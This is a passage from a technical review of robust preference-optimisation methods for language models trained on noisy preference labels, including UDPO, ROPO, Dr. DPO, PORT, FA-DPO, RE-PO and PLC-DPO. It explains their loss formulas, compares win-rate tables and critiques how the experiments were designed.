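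The practical effect of this is less clear. With DPO at β = 0.1, even the correct margin for a 70% preference, 0.85, multiplies the relative probability of the preferred response by almost 5,000. Plain DPO also has no finite best margin on any single pair when each pair has one label. But under plain DPO a model could still learn to keep a moderate margin from many similar pairs with conflicting labels, and a high value of a removes the incentive to do so. *DPO-PRO*, a robust loss from 2025, takes the opposite approach and penalises overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

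Wang and colleagues also extend the claim to noise rates that vary from pair to pair, by choosing a setting high enough to cover the noisiest pair. The same limitation applies, because this setting exaggerates preferences on all the other pairs.

### The 2026 comparison

Wang and colleagues compared UDPO with five other losses on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (HH) and the TL;DR summaries. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B on the original labels and on versions with 20 or 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-5 then compared each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on 1,000 test prompts. One of the five other losses, Dr. DPO, comes from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) and is based on distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for unfavourable versions of the data. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

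| Model | Loss | HH, 0% | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | TL;DR, 0% | TL;DR, 20% | TL;DR, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| | cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| | IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| | rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| | Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| | UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
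| | α-UDPO | 90.4 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| | cDPO | 72.8 | 70.1 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 60.5 | 51.9 |
| | IPO | 71.7 | 68.7 | 63.3 | 82.1 | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| | rDPO | 78.8 | 72.9 | 68.1 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 70.2 |
| | Dr. DPO | 80.2 | 77.7 | 68.2 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 70.5 |
| | UDPO | 83.4 | 81.2 | 73.0 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 71.3 |
| | α-UDPO | 81.3 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 86.3 | 84.9 | 71.5 |

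Averaged over the six settings, UDPO beats plain DPO by about 14 points with either model, but it beats Dr. DPO by only 0.6 points with Llama and 2.8 with Qwen. It clearly loses to Dr. DPO in one setting, TL;DR with 40% flips, where Llama trained with Dr. DPO won 82.9% of comparisons, against 77.2% with UDPO and 78.2% with α-UDPO. One would expect a loss designed for random flips to do best under heavy random noise, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the exception.

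Small differences in the table mean little. A win rate near 80% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.3 points, not counting variation between training runs. With Llama on HH, flipping a fifth of the labels apparently improved IPO by 3.7 points and rDPO by 1.3. The extra errors probably didn't improve the training data, so many of the gaps between the leading methods may be due to chance.

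The results without added flips don't clearly support Wang and colleagues' explanation that UDPO leads there because the datasets contain natural noise. On TL;DR with Llama, IPO assumes no noise rate, yet it beats plain DPO by 14.3 points, slightly more than UDPO does. All these models trained for three passes over the data, long enough for plain DPO to memorise labels and drift from the reference model. A loss that restrains large margins would help with that even if the labels were correct. The search for settings also favoured the robust losses, since cDPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO each had three values to choose from at every noise level, while the paper lists no such search for plain DPO or IPO.

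The values of *a* for UDPO were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so it assumed at least 29% noise even on the original labels. Its success on those labels supports the practical advice to use a high value of *a*. In a separate test with Llama on HH, α-UDPO did best with larger values at every flip rate. These results don't show that nearly half of the original labels are wrong.

### Other models and other kinds of noise

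Wang and colleagues also tested label errors that are more common when two responses are close in quality, which is more realistic than random flips. With Qwen3 1.7B on HH and an average noise rate of 20%, the win rates were 68.7% for DPO, 73.3% for rDPO and 77.9% for UDPO. At 40%, they were 56.4%, 63.7% and 68.0%. This is evidence that UDPO doesn't depend on the noise being uniform, but they didn't include Dr. DPO or IPO in this test.

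On UltraFeedback with no added label flips, Llama 3.1 8B reached 65.4% with DPO, 72.7% with IPO and 74.3% with UDPO. Dr. DPO, which did best in the noisiest TL;DR setting, reached only 65.8%. With Qwen3 8B, all the losses scored within six points of each other, and UDPO was again ahead.

To test URM, the researchers had the SFT model write 20 responses to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and compared that response with the SFT model's ordinary one. With Llama 3.2 3B, URM won an average of 79.4% of comparisons across HH and TL;DR at all three flip rates, while an ordinary reward model won 75.5% and both label smoothing and the reward-model version of rDPO won 75.7%. Picking the best of several responses depends mainly on how the reward model ranks them, so this test wouldn't show whether URM exaggerates the strength of preferences.

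Reinforcement learning is a stricter test because the language model learns to exploit the scores. Qwen3 1.7B was trained this way on HH with 40% of the labels flipped. With an ordinary reward model, it did no better than the SFT model and won 48.5% of comparisons, compared with 56.5% when it was trained with URM.

In a small human evaluation of the DPO-style losses, three annotators each judged responses to 100 HH prompts. The responses came from Qwen3 1.7B models trained with 40% of preference labels flipped. UDPO led plain DPO by 5.0 points with the annotators as judges and by 9.0 on the same comparison with GPT-5 as the judge.

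### Robust losses or corrected labels?

PerpCorrect was not among the baselines, so the comparison doesn't settle whether UDPO is better than correcting the labels. Both methods were compared with rDPO, but on different tasks, so those results can't reliably show which is better. Kong and colleagues found that PerpCorrect beats rDPO at ranking given responses, and Wang and colleagues found that UDPO usually beats rDPO at writing new ones. A fair test would train one copy of a model with UDPO on noisy labels and another with DPO on the same labels after correction by PerpCorrect, then compare their written answers.

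A robust loss needs no surrogate model or clean pairs, and it adds almost no compute to a single training run. But trying three values of η takes three runs, whereas PerpCorrect's correction stage took about as long as one alignment run. Using α-UDPO with a fixed a of 0.8 avoids the search but treats modest majorities as unanimous. A robust loss also leaves the errors in the dataset, so anyone who later uses it to train another model has to deal with them again.

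## Filtering and down-weighting pairs during training

The robust losses cDPO, rDPO and UDPO apply one assumed noise rate to every pair in the dataset. A developer can instead drop or down-weight the most suspect pairs during training, based on how the model currently ranks the two responses in each pair. This leaves the labels unchanged and needs no second model. However, the model used to identify suspect labels is also being trained on them.

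### ROPO: train, filter, repeat

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO* (robust preference optimisation), give each of the N pairs a weight w between 0 and 1. They choose the model and the weights together to minimise

(1/N) × [w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + w_N × loss_N]

The weights must add up to (1 − ρ)N, where ρ is the share of pairs to leave out. Without this constraint, the best solution would be to set every weight to zero. For any given model, the lowest total comes from giving weight 1 to the pairs with the smallest losses and weight 0 to the rest, so the weights act as a filter. Training alternates between two steps:

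1. Hold the weights fixed and train the model on the pairs that remain.
2. Hold the model fixed, calculate the loss on every pair, and drop the share ρ with the largest losses.

Neither step should increase the total loss, which can't fall below zero, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the process converges. This only means that the loss settles, and the dropped pairs may still be the wrong ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover the full method, which adds new pairs to the dataset as it runs.

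### A loss that damps contradicted labels

For the training step, ROPO adds a second term to the DPO loss ℓ(Δ):

ROPO loss = c × [ℓ(Δ) + α σ(−Δ)], with c = 4α / (1 + α)²

The added term, σ(−Δ), is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label. It can't exceed 1, whereas ℓ(Δ) grows without limit as the model disagrees more strongly. The resulting weight on a pair is

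c × σ(−Δ) × [1 + α σ(Δ)]

and the constant c keeps its maximum at 1. With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the weight peaks close to Δ = 0. It is 0.39 at a margin of −3 and levels off at 0.25 for more negative margins. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the labels are wrong and sit at −3 while the rest sit at 3, the wrong labels supply 37% of the total weight, compared with 83% in plain DPO.

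ROPO's added term is the majority-vote loss that UDPO approaches at high settings, so ROPO also exaggerates preferences. If 60% of labels favour a response, the combined loss with α = 14 is lowest when the model gives that response an 88% probability. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because it softens this effect, and they suggest that softening it could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

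They also argue that the added term makes wrong labels easier to find. The benefit comes from training a different model. DPO pulls the model towards the proportions in the noisy labels, which may be close to one half, while the added term pulls it towards confident answers. For a fixed model, the filter would drop the same pairs with either loss, because both losses fall steadily as the margin rises and so rank the pairs identically. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and the true preference on each of two pairs is 60%. A model trained with DPO must be within 4 percentage points of its ideal probabilities to guarantee that a correct label on one pair has a lower loss than a wrong label on the other, while a model trained with the added term alone only needs to be within 50 points.

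When Llama 2 7B was trained on the TL;DR summaries with ROPO, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had wrong labels, compared with about 34% with DPO. The other 40% of the pairs that ROPO would discard were therefore correct. If 20% of all labels were wrong, discarding the whole fifth would halve the noise rate to 10% and lose one in ten of the correct pairs. If 40% were wrong, the noise rate would fall to 35%.

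### Replacing what the filter removed

A dropped pair may contain an important prompt, such as one intended to reduce occupational discrimination. ROPO therefore has the model write three new responses to each dropped pair's prompt. It pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, labels the original as chosen, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

This assumes that the original responses are better than the model's own, which becomes less likely as the model improves. Choosing the comparisons with the lowest loss also favours those that the model already ranks as labelled, from which it learns the least.

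### What ROPO achieved

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on three datasets with 0, 20 or 40% of the labels flipped at random. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and against the dataset's chosen summaries for TL;DR. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Model | Dataset | DPO, 0% | DPO, 20% | DPO, 40% | ROPO, 0% | ROPO, 20% | ROPO, 40% |
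|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| | TL;DR | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 55.9 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| | TL;DR | 56.8 | 42.4 | 35.2 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

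Flipping 40% of the labels never cost ROPO more than 3.4 points, while it cost DPO up to 21.6. ROPO also improved with further training on noisy data. With 20% flips on TL;DR, Llama 2 7B went from 58.4% after one pass through the data to 78.0% after three, while with DPO it slipped from 42.4% to 39.2%. ROPO beat rDPO and cDPO in every setting too. (The paper's appendix prints cDPO's loss with its two weights exchanged, which would train the model towards the wrong response. If the code has the same error, the cDPO results mean little.)

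Liang and colleagues attribute ROPO's lead on the unflipped TL;DR labels (16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama) to natural noise in those labels. But restraining large margins may also have helped, as with UDPO, and so may the replacement pairs, which train the model on its own responses, something plain DPO never does.

They tested the parts of the method separately for Mistral on UltraFeedback:

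| Method | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Loss, filtering and replacement | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

At 40% noise, the loss accounts for 3.7 points of the improvement and filtering for 1.7, while replacement lowers the score slightly. These results don't support the paper's claim that filtering is the most effective part of the method. With 805 test prompts, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance.

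The filter also needs a value for ρ. Liang and colleagues recommend 20%, partly because they believe that 20 to 30% of real preference labels are noisy. If only 5% are wrong, at least three quarters of the pairs the filter discards will be correctly labelled. They acknowledge the risk of removing too many or too few pairs and suggest adapting the share to the data.

In the ICML version, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that ROPO also beat all its baselines under four more practical kinds of noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), by other researchers, reports smaller gains when labels were flipped at random. Averaged over ten runs, ROPO led DPO by 1.3 to 1.8 points on Anthropic's dialogues and by 2.6 to 4.5 on UltraFeedback.

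### Dr. DPO: turning a loss into a weight

Dr. DPO keeps every pair but reduces the influence of those with large losses. Wu and colleagues replace the average DPO loss with

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log [average of exp(−ℓ(Δ) / β′)]

where β′ is a new temperature, separate from DPO's β. At the default β′ = 1, exp(−ℓ(Δ)) is simply σ(Δ), the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. Plain DPO takes the logarithm of each probability and then averages, so a single label with a probability near zero can dominate the result. Dr. DPO averages the probabilities first, which limits the effect of any one label.

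In training, this multiplies DPO's usual weight on a pair by

exp(−ℓ(Δ) / β′) / [average of exp(−ℓ(Δ) / β′) over all pairs]

The table compares three pairs: one the model ranks in line with its label, one on which it is undecided, and one it ranks against its label. The last two columns show the total weight on each pair, including DPO's own factor of σ(−Δ).

| Margin Δ | DPO loss | Multiplier, β′ = 0.5 | Multiplier, β′ = 1 | Multiplier, β′ = 2 | Total weight, DPO | Total weight, Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) |
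|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.35 | 1.91 | 1.54 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

With β′ = 1, the contradicted pair has no more influence than the pair the model has already learned, and the undecided pair has the most. A lower β′ removes almost all of the contradicted pair's influence, while a very high one gives plain DPO. At the start of training, every margin is zero and every multiplier is 1, so the protection appears only once the model has begun to separate the pairs.

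Wu and colleagues derive this loss from distributionally robust optimisation and describe it as training for the worst case, but the method is better understood as optimistic. Worst-case training ordinarily gives more weight to the pairs with the largest losses, whereas mislabelled pairs should get less. Their formula instead selects the reweighted version of the data that the model fits best, within a limit on how far it can depart from the original. The method therefore assumes that the labels that match the model's predictions are the reliable ones.

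The default setting multiplies each pair's DPO weight by a factor proportional to σ(Δ), the simple rule that came close to the learned weights of Meta-Reweighted DPO in some settings. Its ideal solution is the same as a majority vote, because fully preferring the response with more votes maximises the average of σ(Δ). With β′ = 2, the ideal solution turns a 60% majority into 69% rather than 100%.

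### Results for Dr. DPO

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues. With no added flips, reward accuracy was 66.2% for Dr. DPO and 63.6% for plain DPO. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, it was 58.8% for Dr. DPO and 55.2% for DPO. Dr. DPO was more accurate in both cases, but it lost almost as much accuracy to the added noise as DPO did.

The results were different for written answers, which GPT-4 compared with the chosen responses in the dataset. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Wu and colleagues don't explain why Dr. DPO would produce better answers after training on much worse labels, so its 12.7-point lead at 40% noise calls for some caution. They did check that Dr. DPO hadn't simply moved further from the reference model. With Llama 2 13B,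 the win rates were 63.7% for Dr. DPO and 59.1% for DPO.

The best β′ fell as the noise rose, so the setting still depends on how noisy the data are, even though Dr. DPO doesn't need a noise rate as input. Dr. DPO also relies on the model's agreement with the labels, which is a weakness when the labels share a bias. This may be why it did worse than plain DPO in the earlier test with flips that favoured short responses.

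Wu and colleagues also studied errors from SFT, which neither Dr. DPO's weights nor label correction can remove. When they mixed rejected responses into the SFT data and kept the preference pairs unchanged, the best value of DPO's β fell as the share of rejected responses grew. A lower β lets the model move further from its reference model, which makes sense when the reference model has learned from bad examples.

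### Narrower interventions: wDPO and PORT

*wDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of outlying pairs in DPO by winsorising, a statistical technique that pulls extreme values back to a cutoff instead of deleting them. Unlike ROPO's filter, winsorising keeps an unusual pair in the training data but prevents it from dominating an update. A revised version of the paper, *CompassDPO* (2026), focuses on safety training and uses the DPO margin to control the effect of unreliable comparisons on each batch.

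Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, object that a single weight for a whole pair is too coarse. A rejected response may contain sound reasoning, and a chosen one may contain an error. Since the DPO margin is a sum over tokens, they can give each position t in the two responses its own weight:

w(t) = γ × exp(−ρ × [rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token])

A token's rank is the share of all tokens in the batch that have a lower probability under the model. Here ρ is a scaling constant, unrelated to the ρ in ROPO. A position gets less weight when the rejected token is much more probable than the chosen one, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a sign of a wrong label.

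With the published settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weights can range only from 1.11 to 2.02, so no position counts for less than it would in plain DPO. The weights enlarge the margin by roughly half, much as a higher β would. Some of PORT's gain may come from the larger margin rather than from distinguishing good tokens from bad.

Matching tokens by position is also crude. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses naming the capital of Australia, one with "Canberra, which was purpose-built" and the other with "Sydney, as it is the largest city". Comparing "Canberra" with "Sydney" is useful, but the next comparison, between "which" and "as", is not.

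PORT nevertheless did well in their experiments. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing methods that learn from feedback, Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 67.6% with PORT, 61.6% with Dr. DPO and 56.8% with DPO when 30% of labels were flipped. With Qwen3 4B, PORT led Dr. DPO by only 1.1 points. On Anthropic's dialogues with 40% noise, PORT led Dr. DPO by about four points, whether the errors were random or concentrated in close comparisons. Zhu and colleagues list wDPO among their baselines, but their main results don't include it.

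Their analysis also favours a period of ordinary training before down-weighting starts. For random flips, they show that down-weighting is sure to reduce the distortion from noise if the noise rate exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the wrong response. At the start of training, that probability is one half, so the condition fails, and down-weighting removes more good signal than noise. With 20% flips, the model would first need to reach a margin of about 1.4 on a typical pair.

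### Compared with a separate correction stage

None of these methods needs clean pairs, whereas PerpCorrect needs about fifty. Doing without them saves careful labelling but removes the only outside check on a bias that most annotators share. It also leaves a developer with little evidence for choosing β′ or the share of pairs to filter.

Dr. DPO and PORT add almost no computing time, because they reuse probabilities that DPO already calculates. ROPO takes more, because it generates new responses when it drops pairs. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, so dropping a fifth of the pairs means generating about 38,000 responses each time. PerpCorrect's correction stage took about as long as the alignment itself, but a developer who trains several models on the same data has to run it only once.

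A correction stage also produces a corrected dataset. People can check a sample of the flipped labels before training starts and reuse the data with a different model or loss. Dr. DPO's weights change at every step and apply to only one training run. ROPO's list of discarded pairs is easier to save and inspect, but it depends on the model and the round that produced it.

Both PerpCorrect and ROPO can mishandle pairs that are hard but correctly labelled. PerpCorrect may flip such a pair, which adds an error to the dataset, while ROPO only loses the information in it. Filtering and down-weighting are also reversible in principle, since the pair can regain its influence if the model later ranks the responses in the labelled order. But a pair with little or no weight can't do much to change the model's ranking, so whether it regains influence depends on what the model learns from other pairs.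 If the dataset has few similar pairs, the model may never learn the information in that one.

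## Correcting each pair's label during training

PerpCorrect uses a separate surrogate model to correct the labels before alignment begins. FA-DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO, three methods from 2025 and 2026, correct them during alignment. They estimate how likely each pair's label is to be wrong and adjust that pair's influence on training accordingly. If a label seems likely enough to be wrong, they can train the language model on the reversed label.

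### A flip probability for each pair

Robust losses such as UDPO assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that annotators' mistakes depend on what they are reading. Long responses, for example, take more effort to compare. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), therefore gives each pair its own flip probability ε:

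FA-DPO loss = −log [(1 − ε) σ(Δ) + ε σ(−Δ)]

The language model's loss is the UDPO loss with a different noise rate ε for each pair. A logistic regression predicts ε from six features: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log probabilities and implicit DPO rewards. Swapping the labels doesn't change these features, so the regression can learn that labels are unreliable on pairs with long responses, but it can't learn which response is better. That information comes from the margin Δ.

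Training begins with plain DPO, then alternates between updating the regression and updating the language model. When ε exceeds one half, the language model's update lowers the margin instead of raising it. For example, at Δ = 0, plain DPO raises the margin with a weight of 0.5, but FA-DPO with ε = 0.8 lowers it with a weight of 0.3.

The initial period of plain DPO matters because the loss has two equally good solutions. The loss stays the same if every ε is replaced with 1 − ε and every margin is reversed, so a model that has all the preferences backwards can fit the data just as well by treating most labels as wrong. On Golden HH with 20% of labels flipped, reward accuracy was 97 to 99% with the initial period and 77 to 85% without it.

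Xu and colleagues prove that correct flip probabilities lead to correct preferences, and vice versa. Neither proof covers the actual procedure, which has to learn both at once.

### Why random flips are too kind a test

Random flips at any rate below one half leave most labels correct in any large group of pairs, such as the long ones, so a model can safely follow the majority. Errors that depend on content can make most labels wrong in one part of a dataset. Suppose annotators misjudge 80% of the longest fifth of pairs and 5% of the rest. The overall noise rate is 20%, but a model trained with a robust loss set to that rate would learn the wrong preferences for long pairs. FA-DPO can avoid this only if what the model learns from shorter pairs carries over to long ones.

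The experiments in *When Human Preferences Flip* are more extreme. The researchers scored every pair with a randomly initialised logistic model and flipped the label of every pair that scored above a cutoff, so all the labels in that region were wrong. They adjusted the model to reach the desired noise rate. The table shows win rates against the SFT model for Pythia 1B with 40% of labels flipped.

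| Method | UltraFeedback, reward accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate | Golden HH, reward accuracy | Golden HH, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| cDPO | 53.9% | 67.1% | 60.9% | 49.1% |
| rDPO | 47.7% | 57.8% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| ROPO | 54.1% | 67.3% | 62.0% | 49.2% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 69.8% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

In the PerpCorrect experiments, rDPO kept a reward accuracy of 90% on Golden HH with Llama 2 7B when 40% of labels were flipped at random. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it falls to 57%. Plain DPO does about equally badly in both papers. This suggests that tests with random flips overstate how well rDPO handles noisy labels, but the models and training settings differ, and Xu and colleagues didn't run a random-flip control.

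Their test also suits FA-DPO, because the flips depended on the kinds of features it uses. In the runs with added flips, they made the test harder by giving FA-DPO's regression only the length features. Its predictions still explained 87% of the variation in the true flip probabilities, so length must have determined most of the flips. Real mistakes may depend on the subject or the annotator's expertise, which none of the six features measures directly.

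FA-DPO's advantage was smaller with less noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, its win rate exceeded the best alternative's by 12.4 points at 40% noise but by only 0.6 points at 20%. On the original labels, FA-DPO and plain DPO gave Pythia 1B win rates within two points of each other on both datasets.

### RE-PO: estimating who is reliable

Robust enhanced policy optimisation (RE-PO) assigns a reliability R to each annotator, the probability that one of their labels is right. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate it with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that statisticians applied to observers' error rates as early as 1979. It alternates between guessing which labels are right and updating the model that produced the guesses:

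1. Give every annotator a starting reliability, such as 0.9.
2. For each pair in a batch, calculate the probability w that its label is right, using the model's current margin and the annotator's reliability.
3. Train the model on the pair in both directions, with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite one.
4. Move each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the batch.
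5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next batch.

The formula in step 2 is

w = R σ(Δ) / [R σ(Δ) + (1 − R) σ(−Δ)]

At the start of training, Δ is zero and w equals R, so the label gets 90% of the weight. If the model later ranks the pair against its label, w falls to 0.31 at a margin of −3 and to 0.02 at −6.

When R is above one half, a low w weakens a label's influence on DPO training but doesn't reverse its direction, although Cao and colleagues say it turns the training towards the opposite preference. In their formulas, the update raises the margin with a weight of w − σ(Δ), which is always positive for such an R. At Δ = −3 the weight is 0.26, compared with 0.95 for plain DPO. RE-PO reverses labels only from annotators it estimates to be wrong more than half the time. When a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, RE-PO treats them as one person, and each update is then the same as UDPO's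 with η = 1 − R. Unlike UDPO, RE-PO learns the noise rate.

### What RE-PO achieved

Cao and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. They added no label flips and assumed a single annotator. They combined RE-PO with DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, the last two of which need no reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token, while CPO adds a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

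| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, label smoothing | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, label smoothing | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO improved all eight standard versions, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, though simple label smoothing did better in two cases. The largest gain, for DPO with Mistral, depended on the settings. When Cao and colleagues changed either the starting reliability or the speed at which it updates, the win rate fell from 35.5% to between 30.1 and 33.4%. They compared these settings on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they used for the main result, so that result may partly reflect a choice of settings that suited the benchmark.

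Another experiment trained models on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators. RE-PO achieved a higher win rate than DPO with both Mistral (31.8% versus 28.8%) and Llama (41.1% versus 36.7%). It rated most annotators as highly reliable and a minority as much less so. But MultiPref's annotators often disagreed for good reasons, so a low rating may reflect unusual tastes rather than carelessness.

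Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as probably wrong do look wrong. One prompt asked for only the number of a film's category. The chosen response gave the right number, followed by a long series of invented questions and answers. The rejected response gave the same number with a two-sentence explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was right.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flip or tie

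FA-DPO and RE-PO assume that one response is better and try to determine whether the label identifies it. *PLC-DPO* (posterior label correction), from August 2026, adds a third possibility, that the pair gives no useful direction. The responses may be equally good or equally bad, or the model may have too little evidence to rank them. A pair is "clean" if training should follow its label, "flip" if training should reverse it, and "tie" if the model should have no strong preference.

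The evidence is the DPO margin, compared with the margins of other recent pairs. Margins grow during training, so the method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s and calculates

z = (Δ − μ) / s

It then gives each state a score. With the settings of the main experiments, the scores are

- clean: k₁ × exp(z / 0.55)
- flip: k₂ × exp(−z / 0.55)
- tie: k₃ × exp(−|z| / 1.15)

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are fixed starting weights. Dividing each score by their sum gives the routing weights q, which add up to one. A margin well above average favours clean, and one well below average favours flip. The tie score is highest at the average.

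Each state has its own loss. The clean loss is the DPO loss ℓ(Δ), the flip loss is ℓ(−Δ), and the tie loss is log(1 + exp(|Δ|)), which equals the larger of the other two. The tie loss is lowest at Δ = 0, so it pulls the margin towards zero. The corrected loss is the average of the three, weighted by q.

PLC-DPO doesn't rely on this corrected loss alone:

final loss = (1 − γC) × DPO loss + γC × corrected loss

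C is a confidence gate. It is 0 when the three routing weights are equal and 1 when a single state has all the weight:

C = [(largest q − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8

The value of γ sets the overall strength of correction. It is zero during warm-up, the first 7% of training, and then rises to at most 0.85. Each update treats the routing weights as constants, so the model can't lower its loss by changing how it classifies the pair.

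### One pair worked through

Suppose that margins currently average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that one pair has a margin of −0.2. Its z is then −1. The paper doesn't give the starting weights, so take 0.8 for clean and 0.1 each for flip and tie. (If margins followed a bell curve, these values would give average routing weights of 0.66, 0.29 and 0.05, close to the 0.68, 0.27 and 0.06 that the paper reports with 5% of labels flipped.)

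The scores are 0.130 for clean, 0.616 for flip and 0.042 for tie, which gives routing weights of 0.16, 0.78 and 0.05. The confidence C is 0.73, so at full strength the corrected loss makes up 0.85 × 0.73 = 62% of the total.

Plain DPO would raise this pair's margin with a weight of 0.55, and the corrected loss would lower it with a weight of 0.23. Together they give 0.38 × 0.55 − 0.62 × 0.23, or about +0.07. Training therefore still follows the original label, but with much less weight than in plain DPO, even though "flip" has 78% of the routing weight. The table repeats the calculation for other margins. A negative weight means that training follows the reversed label.

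| Margin Δ | z | Clean | Flip | Tie | Weight, DPO | Weight, PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| −0.8 | −2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.14 |

Because z compares a pair's margin with those of other pairs, PLC-DPO can reverse a label even when the margin doesn't contradict it. If margins later average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0 also has a z of −2, and its weight is −0.33. The margin favours neither response, but training would push the model firmly against the label. The pair may be mislabelled, or it may be correct and slow to learn.

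### Results

The main experiments in *PLC-DPO* start from SFT versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 7B and train them for one pass on UltraFeedback, with no labels deliberately flipped. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork-Reward-V2 compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by plain DPO, so a 50% win rate means no improvement over plain DPO. The table compares PLC-DPO with the best of eight other methods on each test.

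| Test | Qwen 1.5B, PLC-DPO | Best other | Phi-2, PLC-DPO | Best other | Qwen 7B, PLC-DPO | Best other | Qwen 7B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 52.5 | 51.2 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 55.0 | 53.3 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 58.1 | 58.7 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 57.7 | 52.6 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 42.6 |
| MT-Bench | 42.5 | 55.0 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 51.3 |
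| Vicuna | 66.9 | 61.3 | 77.5 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 48.1 |
| Evol-Instruct | 58.8 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.2 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 45.8 | 54.8 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 65.4 | 53.0 | 36.5 |

PLC-DPO came first in 15 of the 21 comparisons. With the smallest model, it lost to plain DPO on MT-Bench and on the Anthropic dialogues. MT-Bench and Vicuna have only 80 prompts each, so their win rates have a standard error of five to six points.

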